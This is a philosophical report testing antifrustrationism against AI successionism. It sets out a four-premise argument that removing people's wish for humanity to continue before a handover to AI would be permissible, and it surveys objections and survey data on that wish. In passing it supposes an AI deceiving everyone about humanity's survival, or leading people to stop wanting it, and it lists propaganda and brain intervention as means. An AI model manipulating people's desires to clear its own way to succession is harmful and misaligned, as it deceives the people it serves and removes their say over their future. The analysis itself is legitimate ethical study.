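# Removing people's wish for humanity to continue before a handover to AI

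## Desires, frustration and the proposal to hand the future to AI

Antifrustrationism is the theory that a frustrated desire makes a world worse, while a satisfied desire makes it no better than it would have been if nobody had had the desire. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige named and defended the theory in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998).

Fehige was mainly interested in whether there is any good in creating new people whose desires will be satisfied. But the theory also applies to people who already exist, most of whom seem to want humanity to continue. Some people who build AI or write about it now argue that AI systems should succeed humanity, which would frustrate that desire. If a satisfied desire is worth no more than an absent one, however, removing the desire beforehand looks as good as satisfying it, and AI could then replace humanity without frustrating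 anyone's wish for humanity to continue.

### What it is for a desire to be satisfied

A desire here means wanting something to be the case. Fehige writes of preferences, and this section uses the two words interchangeably. A desire is satisfied if the world is the way the person wants it to be and frustrated if it is not, regardless of what the person feels or knows.

A theory built on desires has to distinguish a satisfied desire from a feeling of satisfaction. Suppose a man wants his brother, who emigrated and stopped writing, to be in good health. If the brother is well, the man's desire is satisfied, even if he worries for the rest of his life. If the brother died years ago and a cousin, out of kindness, forges cheerful letters from him, the man feels satisfied but his desire is frustrated. Everyday speech uses "satisfied" for both the feeling and the fact because they usually go together.

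It also has to distinguish frustration from suffering. Ajantaival (2024), in *Minimalist Axiologies*, asks whether creating other things can counterbalance suffering. Fehige asks about preferences, and the forged letters show that a preference can be frustrated without hurting anyone.

The continuation wish is the desire that humanity go on existing. It is a desire about the world, largely about a future that the people who have it will never see, so a false belief that humanity will continue cannot satisfy it. If an AI system convinced everybody, just before humanity ended, that humanity would last another million years, people would be content but their wish would still be frustrated. Anyone who wanted to end humanity without frustrating the continuation wish would therefore have to remove the wish itself, since reassuring people would not help.

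Fehige attaches two conditions to the theory. He assumes that the goodness of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated, and he compares a satisfied preference with no preference "ceteris paribus", or with everything else equal. The theory is an axiology, a ranking of worlds as better or worse. Fehige goes on to derive moral principles from it, but someone could accept the ranking and still deny that it settles what people may do.

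### Who wants AI to succeed humanity

The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 that machines might rightly take humanity's place, as did the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued for this more explicitly in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). He reasoned that if people can give future generations a significantly better world with comparatively little sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He thought it plausible that people would soon be able to create artificially intelligent creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they chose. Such creatures could have better lives than humans, he argued, so humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

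The view became known in the technology industry through a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday celebration in 2015, when the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Scott Alexander discusses the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, followed in 2022. This movement calls for developing advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Journalists now call people with such views AI successionists.

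The fullest report on the proposal's supporters is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel. In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that people would want it to replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it. The guests included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Faggella argued, roughly, that consciousness may be the rarest and most valuable thing that exists, because it makes experience and moral value possible. He compared humanity to a torch that carries consciousness as its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences and forms of value that humans can't imagine, he thought people should let it. Some of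 the guests wanted humans to merge with machines instead. One researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, since AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

Faggella also hosts a podcast on the subject. One episode, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, explores the British cosmologist's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis goes further and makes succession the purpose of the species, writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon" (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). Even Musk may have moved towards this view. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts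 a computer and then gives way to the main system). Musk did not quite say that machines should replace humans, but many readers, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, took him to mean that, as Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

In Vox, Samuel describes successionism as highly influential and no longer fringe, but she was reporting from an event where Faggella had chosen the guests. Teslo, writing from San Francisco, doubted that the position was popular or common, despite having overheard people say that all humans could disappear if something better replaced them. Both may be right if successionists are few but in influential positions.

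Successionists want different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as it now exists. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) complains that the label hides a second group, who reject replacement by newly built AI but want humans to turn themselves into digital posthumans. Torres, a critic of both groups, expects the biological species to die out either way. Members of the second group could reply that humanity would continue in a new form, so the disagreement is partly about what people want when they want humanity to continue.

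The handover discussed in this report is easily confused with "handoverism", the idea that humanity should survive but let AI direct its future. The larger debate over handoverism reached the newspapers in late 2026. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), defends a version in which AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. According to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject handoverism. Williams (2026) doubts Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. From here on, "handover" means only a transition after which AI systems inherit the future and humanity ends.

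### The objectors

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, opposed succession at Faggella's own symposium, saying that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. In Vox, Samuel objects to the successionists' claim that people should accept their own obliteration if a more valuable species can take over. Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. Pope Leo has asked people to "remain profoundly human" in the age of AI, but Samuel finds this insufficient as a guide because human beings have never stopped changing.

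Alexander's position in Astral Codex Ten is more conditional. He could accept some AI successors, but would want to know whether they were conscious, whether they were distinct individuals, and whether they cared about things like art and philosophy. Even if they met all these criteria, something would still bother him, which he explains by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander thinks even Page would agree that humans should use some clever trick to defeat them. His reason is that the basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any superiority the aliens might have. He adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace humans by force.

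That last condition is weaker than it may look. An AI that first led people to stop wanting humanity to continue might meet it without using anything most people would call force.

### Grant the wish, override it or extinguish it

Samuel writes in Vox that most people are "definitely not okay with" handing the future to AI, and Teslo assumes that the majority want humanity to survive. These are observers' judgements, not poll results, but it would be surprising if they were wrong. A handover carried out while most people still want humanity to continue would frustrate a very large number of desires, many of them strong.

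There are three ways to treat people's wish for humanity to continue: grant it, override it by handing the future to AI while people still have it, or remove it before the handover. Shiller's argument would permit overriding the wish if the successors' lives were good enough, because it weighs the benefit of a better world against the harm to present people, and frustrating their wish can count as part of that harm.

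An antifrustrationist cannot argue that the successors' satisfied desires, even billions of them, would make up for a single frustrated one, because on this theory satisfied desires add nothing. Only preventing frustration somewhere else could make up for it. Faggella's hope of boundless new bliss has the same difficulty, at least so far as bliss is valuable because it gives someone what they want. In this respect, antifrustrationism gives little support to the usual case for succession.

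One way to deal with people's wish for humanity to continue is to extinguish it before the handover, by making them stop wanting this without bringing about what they wanted. Deceiving people about whether they will get what they want is different, because it leaves the desire in place. Raising children who never form the desire is also different, because those children have no such desire to lose. Someone might extinguish the wish by argument, propaganda or direct intervention in the brain. The change might also come about without a plan, through the spread of ideologies that present replacement as no catastrophe. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects such ideologies to spread.

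| Treatment of the wish | Does humanity continue? | Do people still want it to at the handover? | Effect of the wish on the value of the world, if antifrustrationism is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Yes | There is no handover | None |
| Override | No | Yes | Makes it worse |
| Extinguish first | No | No | None, provided that a lost desire cannot be frustrated |

On a theory that counts satisfied desires as good, the first row would score above the third. Under antifrustrationism, the two rows score the same even though they differ in whether humanity survives, because survival counts only through what people want.

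### The argument in four premises

The reasoning can now be set out in full.

1. A satisfied desire is no better than no desire.
2. A desire that people have lost before the handover is not frustrated by it.
3. Extinguishing the desire costs nothing else that matters.
4. If an outcome is at least as good as the alternative, bringing it about is permissible.

The conclusion is that it would be permissible to extinguish the continuation wish and then hand the future to AI.

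Suppose that humanity continues and the wish for it to continue is granted. Let *r* be the badness of all the other frustrated desires in that world. By premise 1, the granted wish adds no value, so the total badness is *r*. Now let *w* be the badness of frustrating the wish, summed over everyone who has it. A handover that overrides the wish produces a total of *r* + *w*, if nothing else changes. If people lose the wish first, *w* drops out of the sum by premise 2, and by premise 3 nothing else raises the total above *r*. The world with the handover is then at least as good as the world in which humanity survives, so by premise 4 the handover is permissible.

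Only premise 1 is Fehige's thesis, and he defends it at length. Premise 2 is a claim about time. Antifrustrationism ranks frustrated desires below satisfied and absent ones, but that ranking does not settle whether a desire can still be frustrated after the person has lost it. Premise 3 covers both changing people's minds and the handover that follows, and "nothing else that matters" includes every other desire that either might frustrate. It would also include anything of value besides desires, if there is any, though Fehige's starting assumption excludes that. Premise 4 belongs to ethics and not to the ranking of worlds, and anyone who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they lead to equally good results will not accept it as it stands.

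None of the successionists described above argues this way. Shiller appeals to the better lives that artificial creatures would have, and Faggella to the spread of consciousness and value. Both would need satisfied desires, or something like them, to count for more than Fehige allows. The four-premise argument tests antifrustrationism by adding three assumptions to Fehige's thesis. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise, and an antifrustrationist who rejects it must reject premise 2, 3 or 4.

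## Why a satisfied desire might be no better than no desire

Premise 1 of the argument goes against the natural assumption that, if it is good for people to get what they want, more satisfied desires make for a better world. The total preference view rests on that assumption. It holds that satisfied desires add value, frustrated desires subtract it, and the balance should be as high as possible.

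The political philosopher John Rawls objected in 1982 that anyone who reasons this way has to be ready to abandon attachments and loyalties whenever different aims promise more satisfaction overall. Brian Barry replied in 1989 that Rawls had picked the wrong version of the idea. On the plausible version, Barry thought, it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have. Someone who believes this can be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) asks whether any general theory of well-being can capture Barry's distinction. The first candidate is antifrustrationism, and Fehige and the philosopher Toby Handfield have each defended a version of it.

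### Kate and the red tree

Fehige argues that giving someone a new desire and satisfying it leaves them neither better nor worse off. In one example, someone paints the tree closest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a new desire, and it is satisfied, but Fehige thinks nobody has done her a favour, and most readers will probably agree. On the total preference view, however, Kate has gained something, and she would have gained more from a stronger pill. With enough pills and paint, these gains could outweigh any amount of disappointment in the rest of her life.

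The example depends on everything else being equal. Kate must not enjoy thinking about the tree or already have a general wish for new enthusiasms, and nobody in Sydney can mind the paint. If any of these assumptions failed, the pill and the paint would affect other desires, and an antifrustrationist could agree that Kate was better or worse off as a result. Fehige's thesis is only about what one extra desire and its satisfaction together add to a world. Real cases almost never isolate this, so the thesis is hard to test against everyday examples.

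Fehige also appeals to what it is rational to want. Before Kate takes the pill, she does not care what colour the tree is. Nothing she wants gives her a reason to take the pill, and she would make no mistake by declining. Once she has taken it, she has a reason to satisfy her new wish for the tree to be painted, but that reason cannot show that acquiring the wish was a good idea. St. Jules (2019), in *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, makes the same point about interests, which give people "reasons for their satisfaction, not for their existence".

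Now suppose the pill would make Kate long for the tree to be blue, and nobody has any blue paint. An antifrustrationist thinks she does have a reason to refuse this pill. This half of the thesis is just as intuitive, but her present desires explain it less well, because she cares no more about blue trees than red ones.

Fehige moves from ranking worlds to morality. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes, in a passage quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*. On his view, there is moral reason to satisfy existing preferences but no reason to add satisfied ones. The title of his paper refers to the Pareto principle, a rule from economics that one state of affairs is better than another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Economists normally apply the rule to a fixed group of people. Extending it to possible people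 requires a way to compare existing with never existing, which antifrustrationism supplies. On this view, someone who never exists has no frustrated preferences, and so does exactly as well as someone whose every preference is satisfied. Failing to create a happy person therefore leaves nobody worse off, whereas creating a miserable person makes someone worse off. This fits a common belief that there is no duty to have a child because it would be happy, but there is a duty not to have one whose life would be wretched.

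Fehige himself believes his starting assumption, that only preferences matter. In the preface to *Preferences*, the volume that contains the paper, Fehige and Wessels (1998) state their belief that morality is essentially about welfare, and welfare about preferences. They admit that some people regard this as unsound and old-fashioned. A reader who thinks that knowledge or beauty has value of its own can still accept the verdict on Kate, but not the claim that a world's value depends on frustration alone.

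### Adding up the frustration

Suppose that every desire has a strength, a positive number for how much the person wants the thing. The badness of a world is then the sum of the strengths of its frustrated desires:

*B* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the strengths of the *n* frustrated desires in that world. Satisfied desires do not appear in the sum. The lowest possible badness is zero, which a world has if every desire in it is satisfied or if it contains no desires.

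An example with invented numbers shows where this differs from the total preference view. Suppose that before the pill, Kate's satisfied desires have a combined strength of 6 and her frustrated desires a combined strength of 4. Suppose also that the wish for a red tree has a strength of 5.

| | Strength of satisfied desires | Strength of frustrated desires | Value on the total preference view | Badness under antifrustrationism |
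|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Pill, and the tree is red | 11 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Pill, and the tree is green | 6 | 9 | −3 | 9 |

The two theories disagree about whether giving Kate the pill and painting the tree is better than leaving her alone, but they agree that once she has taken the pill, painting the tree is better than leaving it green. Under antifrustrationism, it still matters whether people get what they want, although critics could easily get the opposite impression from the slogan that satisfied desires are worth nothing.

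The formula goes further than Fehige's thesis in two ways. It requires desires to have strengths on a common scale, but according to the title of a 2016 paper in Fehige's *Selected Publications*, many attitudes will never have "a satisfactory general metric". It also requires adding up the frustrations of different people. The Pareto principle doesn't require this, and someone could accept that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference without adding one person's frustration to another's.

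On Fehige's account, the desires that enter the sum include preferences people are unaware of having. A person's attitude counts if they would have it towards something once they represented it fully to themselves. Many people have probably never asked themselves whether they want humanity to continue, but if the thought of its ending would horrify them once they took it in, they have the continuation wish in Fehige's sense. Distracting people from the subject would therefore not extinguish the wish. Extinguishing it would require changing how people would respond if they thought the matter through.

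### Singer's ledger

It may seem odd that painting the tree is worth so much to Kate after she takes the pill, when the pill and the paint together are worth nothing. This makes sense if, as the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer suggests, creating an unsatisfied preference is like entering a debit in "a kind of moral ledger", and satisfying the preference "merely cancels out the debit". Taking the pill creates a debit of 5 and painting the tree cancels it, so Kate's balance is the same as before she took the pill.

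An example from Dietz shows the appeal of Singer's model. Someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic. The hypnosis does not seem to benefit her. But now that she wants the book, getting it does seem good for her, and a friend would have a reason to buy it for her. Now suppose a bystander knows about the hypnosis in advance, cannot prevent it, and orders the book early so that it arrives in time. Dietz finds it hard to deny that the bystander benefits her. A theory on which artificially created desires never count cannot explain this. On Singer's model, the hypnotist created a debit by giving her the desire, and anyone who supplies the book clears it.

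The ledger illustrates antifrustrationism but gives no independent reason to believe it. A supporter of the total preference view can draw up an equally consistent ledger. On the numbers in the table, the pill alone takes Kate from 2 to −3, a loss of 5, and painting the tree then takes her from −3 to 7, a gain of 10. The satisfaction cancels the debit and leaves a credit of 5. To choose between the two ledgers, one has to look at cases and ask whether satisfying a desire leaves any credit once the debit is cancelled.

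### A drug that creates a craving for itself

The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone injects a woman with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes each morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. Parfit finds it implausible that the injection benefits her. On the total preference view it does, and over some decades the benefit would become enormous. On the antifrustrationist's account she gains nothing, because satisfying a desire the drug created leaves her no better off than if she had never had it.

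Chris Heathwood, a leading defender of desire theories of well-being, has criticised the example. *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood 2022) distinguishes two senses of wanting something, which suggests one way to resist the example. Wanting something can mean finding it appealing, or only being disposed to choose it and bring it about. Someone planning an afternoon with a friend uses both senses when she says, "I don't want us to do what I want, I want us to do what you want." If the woman in Parfit's case is merely driven to take the drug each morning and finds nothing appealing in it, a total preference view that counts only attraction does not imply that she benefits. If she does find it appealing every morning, it is less obvious that she gets nothing from it.

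Anyone who thinks that what matters is people's preferences about their lives as wholes has another way to avoid the conclusion that satisfied desires are worthless. *Desire-Fulfilment theory* (Heathwood, 2015) contrasts theories that add up particular satisfied desires with theories on which the best life is the one the person most wants to lead. The two kinds of theory can rank lives differently, because people may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction. Most people offered Parfit's drug would rather live without it, and on the second kind of theory this could explain why the injection does them no good.

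The drug and the pill make it plausible that *some* satisfied desires add nothing, but Fehige needs premise 1 to hold for all of them, other things being equal. The desires in these examples are unusual, since they are either trivial or compulsive and somebody else induced them. Connie Rosati has argued, in a passage that Dietz quotes, that what a person comes to care about after hypnosis, brain surgery or religious indoctrination may be as alien to her as things she could never care about. Somebody who holds the total preference view might therefore discount desires with the wrong sort of history and count the rest. But if a hypnotically induced desire counts for nothing, then buying the woman *The Song of Roland* does nothing for her, which is hard to believe.

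### New enthusiasms and empty lives

Other examples suggest that a satisfied desire can be better than no desire. Heathwood observes that introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish they will come to love seems to benefit them. Suppose a woman takes a colleague to her choir. He has never sung and had no wish to, but within a year it is the part of the week he looks forward to most. It would be strange to tell him that he is no better off because the choir only met a want it had created.

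An antifrustrationist can reply that the man had plenty of relevant desires before he ever sang. He wanted enjoyment, company and perhaps something to do on winter evenings, and the choir gave him these. This explains much of the apparent benefit. To test whether it explains all of it, we can imagine that he was never bored or lonely and had no wish for a better life. Many people would still think that the choir added something to his life. The antifrustrationist has to disagree, and must even say that the choir left him slightly worse off if he now longs for a solo and never gets one. But a man with no wish for a better life is so unlike anyone we know that it is hard to be confident what would be good for him. The hobby therefore counts against premise 1, but less than it first appears to.

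A person who cares about hardly anything is a more serious problem for antifrustrationism. Dietz thinks it plausible that such a life seriously lacks something, yet under the formula it is close to perfect because it contains hardly any desires to frustrate. People who have lost interest in everything through depression often wish they could care again, and an antifrustrationist can count that wish as frustrated. But if they lost that wish too, their lives would be better according to the formula. This matters for the handover because extinguishing desires on a large scale moves people toward such a life.

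Another objection is that if giving people a desire that will be frustrated harms them, as nearly everyone agrees, then giving them one that will be satisfied should benefit them. Antifrustrationists can reply that Kate's satisfied desire for a red tree seems to do her no good, while a desire for an unobtainable blue one seems to do her some harm. If that judgement is right, the asymmetry is real even if nobody can explain it. But the judgement is about a case that Fehige deliberately made trivial, whereas the satisfied desire in the choir case matters to the person who has it.

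### Whether any life is worth starting

The most common objection to antifrustrationism is that it is extremely pessimistic. Suppose a woman lives to ninety among people she loves, does the work she hoped to do, and dies with only one wish unfulfilled, to see the northern lights. If the strength of that wish is 1, the badness of her life is 1, compared with 0 if she had never existed. Antifrustrationism therefore implies that her life was worse for her than never being born, and that it would have been no better than never being born even if she had seen the northern lights. Fehige accepts this, as does David Benatar, the philosopher best known for arguing that coming into existence is always a harm. Dietz expects that many people would hesitate to follow them.

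A defender can soften the conclusion somewhat by pointing out that it concerns starting lives, not ending them. People who are alive usually want to go on living, and death frustrates that desire along with many others. This is a good answer for most adults, but Dietz mentions a newborn infant, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, who may all lack significant desires about the distant future. Each would form such desires if they lived, and it seems very bad for them to die, but this is difficult to explain if satisfying new desires doesn't count as a benefit. The teenager and the lover may have more preferences than they are aware of, if Fehige is right that what counts is how they would respond on fully imagining the future. This does not help with the infant, who cannot imagine it.

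One person's existence can also spare others frustration. If the woman who never saw the northern lights was a doctor, the world may well have been better with her in it. But this cannot justify everyone's existence at once, because if there had been no people, nobody would have needed a doctor. So any populated world can at best equal an empty one, and in practice it will be worse.

The argument about the handover assumed that the total badness of all other frustrated desires was *r* in both worlds, which favoured survival. If humanity continues, future generations will want things they do not get, and each disappointment will add to the total. An antifrustrationist would therefore have to rank an ending that frustrates nobody *above* survival, unless the AI systems that took over had frustrated desires of their own. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject premise 1 outright, which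 is not unreasonable. Fehige would presumably answer that people recoil from the conclusion because they are already alive and attached to things, which nobody in an empty world would be.

Most of the published criticism comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different people. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with preventing future suffering, lists eight critical works and judges those by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug the most interesting. Holtug's is about the value of coming into existence, Danielsson's is called *Between the Repugnant and the Gloomy?*, and Ryberg's title is a question about whether the repugnant conclusion is repugnant. The repugnant conclusion is Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better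 than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The total preference view implies this claim, because small surpluses of satisfaction add up. Antifrustrationism does not, because on that view extra people can never improve a world merely by being satisfied.

Antifrustrationism has its own version of the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world contains a single person whose every important desire is frustrated, with a total strength of 100. Another contains a million people with wonderful lives, each of whom has one frustrated desire of strength 0.01. If frustrations are added up across people, the second world has a badness of 10,000 and ranks far below the first. An antifrustrationist can avoid this by refusing to add them up and relying only on the Pareto principle, which ranks one world above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The two worlds contain different people,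 and on this view each of them would have been better off never existing. Each world is therefore worse for the people in it, so the principle leaves the two unranked. But the view is still pessimistic, because it ranks an empty world above the world of a million, since the empty world is better for all of them and worse for no one.

### Whether frustration has become an objective evil

Dietz's other objection is less familiar and perhaps more damaging for anyone drawn to desire theories. Those theories appeal partly because they let people determine what is good for them. On an objective theory, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they care about them. Hedonism is objective in this sense because it implies that pleasure is good even for someone who does not want any.

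Dietz argues that the total preference view is closer to hedonism than it looks, because it treats satisfied desires as something to accumulate, whether or not the person wants more of them. Barry's slogan was attractive because it seemed to avoid this and start from what people already want. According to Dietz, antifrustrationism does not start there either. It removes the objective good but keeps an objective evil, having a frustrated desire, which people have reason to avoid even if they do not mind it. Its structure resembles that of a hedonism on which pain is bad and pleasure is worth nothing, or a theory on which delusion is bad for people and knowledge is not good for them.

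Kate's blue-tree pill illustrates Dietz's point. She has no desire now about the colour of the tree, and she may have none about her future desires either. If her reasons come only from what she wants, it is unclear why she should refuse the pill. If she should still refuse it, then frustration is bad whether or not she cares about it.

One reply is that, in practice, antifrustrationism protects people's existing desires better than the total preference view does. The total preference view allows someone to override what people want in exchange for enough new satisfied desires, which is close to what Rawls objected to. Antifrustrationism does not allow that trade. But it protects desires only from being frustrated. Someone who took a person's desires seriously for that person's sake would be troubled by a plan to delete them, but if the aim is less frustration in the world, deleting a desire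 may be as good as satisfying it. The four-premise argument relies on this difference between respecting desires and minimising frustration, so Dietz's objection helps explain why an antifrustrationist is vulnerable to the argument.

### Aversion as the basic bad

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, doubts that the frustration of a desire is bad in itself. Kagan argues that someone who does not get what they want misses an improvement in well-being, which is different from suffering a positive harm, just as a moment without pleasure is different from a moment of pain. A supporter of the total preference view could accept this and find some other bad to weigh against satisfaction, but antifrustrationism could not accommodate it, because it gives satisfaction no value. There would then be no improvement to miss, and desires would make no difference to the value of anything.

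Heathwood answers Kagan by comparing two overcast days, one when a person does not care whether the sun is out and one when the person wants sunshine. The day with the unfulfilled desire seems worse, and since the other day is neutral, wanting sun and not getting it must be positively bad. Fehige needs this comparison between a frustrated desire and no desire. Heathwood assumes that satisfaction is good, but the judgement about the two days does not seem to depend on that.

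It is less clear that the frustrated desire is what makes the day worse. People who want sunshine usually also dislike the cloud, and Heathwood tentatively concludes that the dislike is what counts. On this aversion view, the basic bad is being averse to something that is the case. One argument for the view is that being averse to what one has is a closer opposite of a satisfied desire than wanting something absent. The opposite of being tall is being short, not merely failing to be tall, and in the same way the opposite of wanting what one has is being averse to it.

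The other argument concerns very simple minds. An animal could be averse to a smell while smelling it but be unable to form the idea of the smell's absence. It could not find that absence appealing, so in that sense it would have no frustrated desire. If its situation is still bad for it, as it surely is, then frustration cannot be the only basic bad. This conclusion does not follow if desires are dispositions to act, because an animal disposed to get away from a smell would then count as wanting it gone. Heathwood accepts that frustration and aversion are the same on that view, but he thinks the felt kind of desire is the kind that matters to well-being.

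Separating desire from aversion in human beings requires a person who wants something without being averse to going without it. Heathwood imagines a passenger on the train from Edinburgh to St Andrews who hears a rumour of free beer. The passenger would love one, but is too level-headed to be disappointed if the rumour is false. If no beer comes, the passenger has a frustrated desire but no aversion. Anyone who thinks the journey is no worse than it would have been without the desire has a reason to prefer the aversion view.

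An antifrustrationist could accept this and add up only the strengths of people's aversions to things that are the case. The argument about the handover would then need rewording, but it would still apply. Some people may want humanity to continue in the way the passenger wants a beer, and on the revised theory ending humanity would not be bad for them. Most people who care about the matter probably also dread the end of humanity, and someone would have to remove that dread. This might require less than removing the wish for humanity to continue, because a person who had stopped dreading extinction could still like the idea of humanity going on without this counting against ending it.

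### From creating desires to removing them

Kate, the woman on Parfit's drug, the reader of *The Song of Roland*, and the man in the choir all acquire new desires, whereas people already have the continuation wish. Fehige's abstract compares a preference that exists and is satisfied with one that does not exist, and does not mention a preference that someone has for many years and then loses. Removing the continuation wish shortly before the handover would not make it a wish that never existed, because billions of people would already have had it. The verdict on Kate therefore does not support premise 2, which is about lost desires.

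Fehige wrote his paper for a symposium whose abstract, in Fehige and Wessels's volume, distinguishes merely possible preferences from actual ones. The actual ones include those that "have existed", and so include a wish that people have lost. If such a wish can still be satisfied or frustrated, the handover may frustrate it. In Singer's ledger model, the debit was entered when people formed the wish, and the only way to cancel it is to give them what they wanted.

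## The wish that humanity continue and the desires that depend on it

Anyone trying to remove people's wish for humanity to continue would first have to know what that wish consists of. People have different reasons for it, and some of their other desires can be fulfilled only if humanity continues.

### Why people want humanity to continue

An astronomer might want people to exist in ten thousand years, although she has no idea who they will be and expects nothing from them. A mother might want humanity to continue because her small daughter will need friends, doctors and perhaps children of her own. A lexicographer who has spent thirty years on the dictionary of a dying language might want humanity to continue because otherwise nobody will use the dictionary.

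Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, offers a way to describe some of these differences. Barrett thinks a desire has an object, a strength, and often a target, the person for whose sake someone has it. A father who wants his daughter to win an award may want it for her sake or for his own. The mother wants humanity to continue for her daughter's sake, whereas the astronomer wants it for nobody's sake in particular. The lexicographer wants it as a means to having his dictionary used.

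These wishes require humanity to survive for different lengths of time. If the mother cares only about her daughter, another ninety years or so may be enough. The dictionary might need a few centuries. The astronomer's wish fails if humanity dies out in five thousand years, even if everyone's life goes well until then. Most people probably have several such reasons and could not say how much each contributes.

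The wishes also differ in how someone could remove them. If a persuader got the mother to stop wanting humanity to continue, but left her love for her daughter and her belief that the girl will need other people, she would probably soon want it again, because the wish follows from the love and the belief. To remove it for good, the persuader would have to change what she expects for her daughter or how much she cares about her. The astronomer's wish does not rest on another desire, so it could disappear without her other desires changing. But it may be harder to argue her out of it if no argument led her to it.

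Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, defends a wish of this kind without justifying it further. Successionists often ask her why moral value should require biological humans. She agrees that defining value that way would be hard to justify, but says she doesn't rely on such a definition. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she objects to replacing humanity for the same reason. She would accept very gradual change, in which each generation grew out of the last and endorsed what followed.

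Panickssery describes this preference as hardwired by biology. One commenter objected that a preference for hurting one's opponents is also hardwired, and is something to work against. This shows that a biological origin cannot justify a preference, but Panickssery does not need it to. Many people who notice an urge to hurt rivals would rather not have it, while far fewer would say that about preferring their own children. On Fehige's theory, the wish needs no justification, since it counts simply because people have it. But this helps Panickssery only to a limited extent, because if a wish can count without any reason behind it, an antifrustrationist cannot object to its removal by arguing that it was reasonable.

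### How common the wish is

The most direct evidence comes from surveys of how bad people think human extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 US adults whether it would be "bad" or "not bad", and 78% chose bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked what kind of outcome extinction in the next hundred years would be, and allowed a neutral answer. In two US samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143, between 66% and 70% called it bad and 7% to 9% called it good. The remaining 21% to 27% said neither, so a sizeable minority may have no wish for humanity to continue, or none they are aware of.

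It is harder to say how strong the wish is. In the larger US sample of Coleman and colleagues, participants rated how bad extinction would be at an average of 5.56 on a scale from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). Yet when the same people ranked eight social issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. They could still have cared a great deal about humanity continuing and ranked the risk low because they thought extinction was unlikely. The median US participant put the chance of extinction this century at only 5%.

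A person may also call extinction bad only because it would kill everyone. Schubert and colleagues tried to separate this from concern for the species. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was greater, the one from no catastrophe to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. Anyone counting deaths should choose the first step, while anyone who cared mostly about the species should choose the second, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. The table shows how many chose the second step under four versions of the question.

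| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and participants read a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survival would lead to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Without prompting, most people seem to think mainly of the deaths. Concern for the species is clearer in the sterility version, where nobody dies, although the US increase could be due to chance. That version still doesn't isolate the wish that humanity continue, because total sterility also denies more people the children they want.

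If a few sentences about the long term can double the British figure, unprompted answers may understate how many people have the wish in Fehige's sense, which covers preferences they are unaware of. The effect of a happy future also suggests that somebody could weaken the wish by making people gloomy about humanity's prospects, without arguing that AI deserved to take over.

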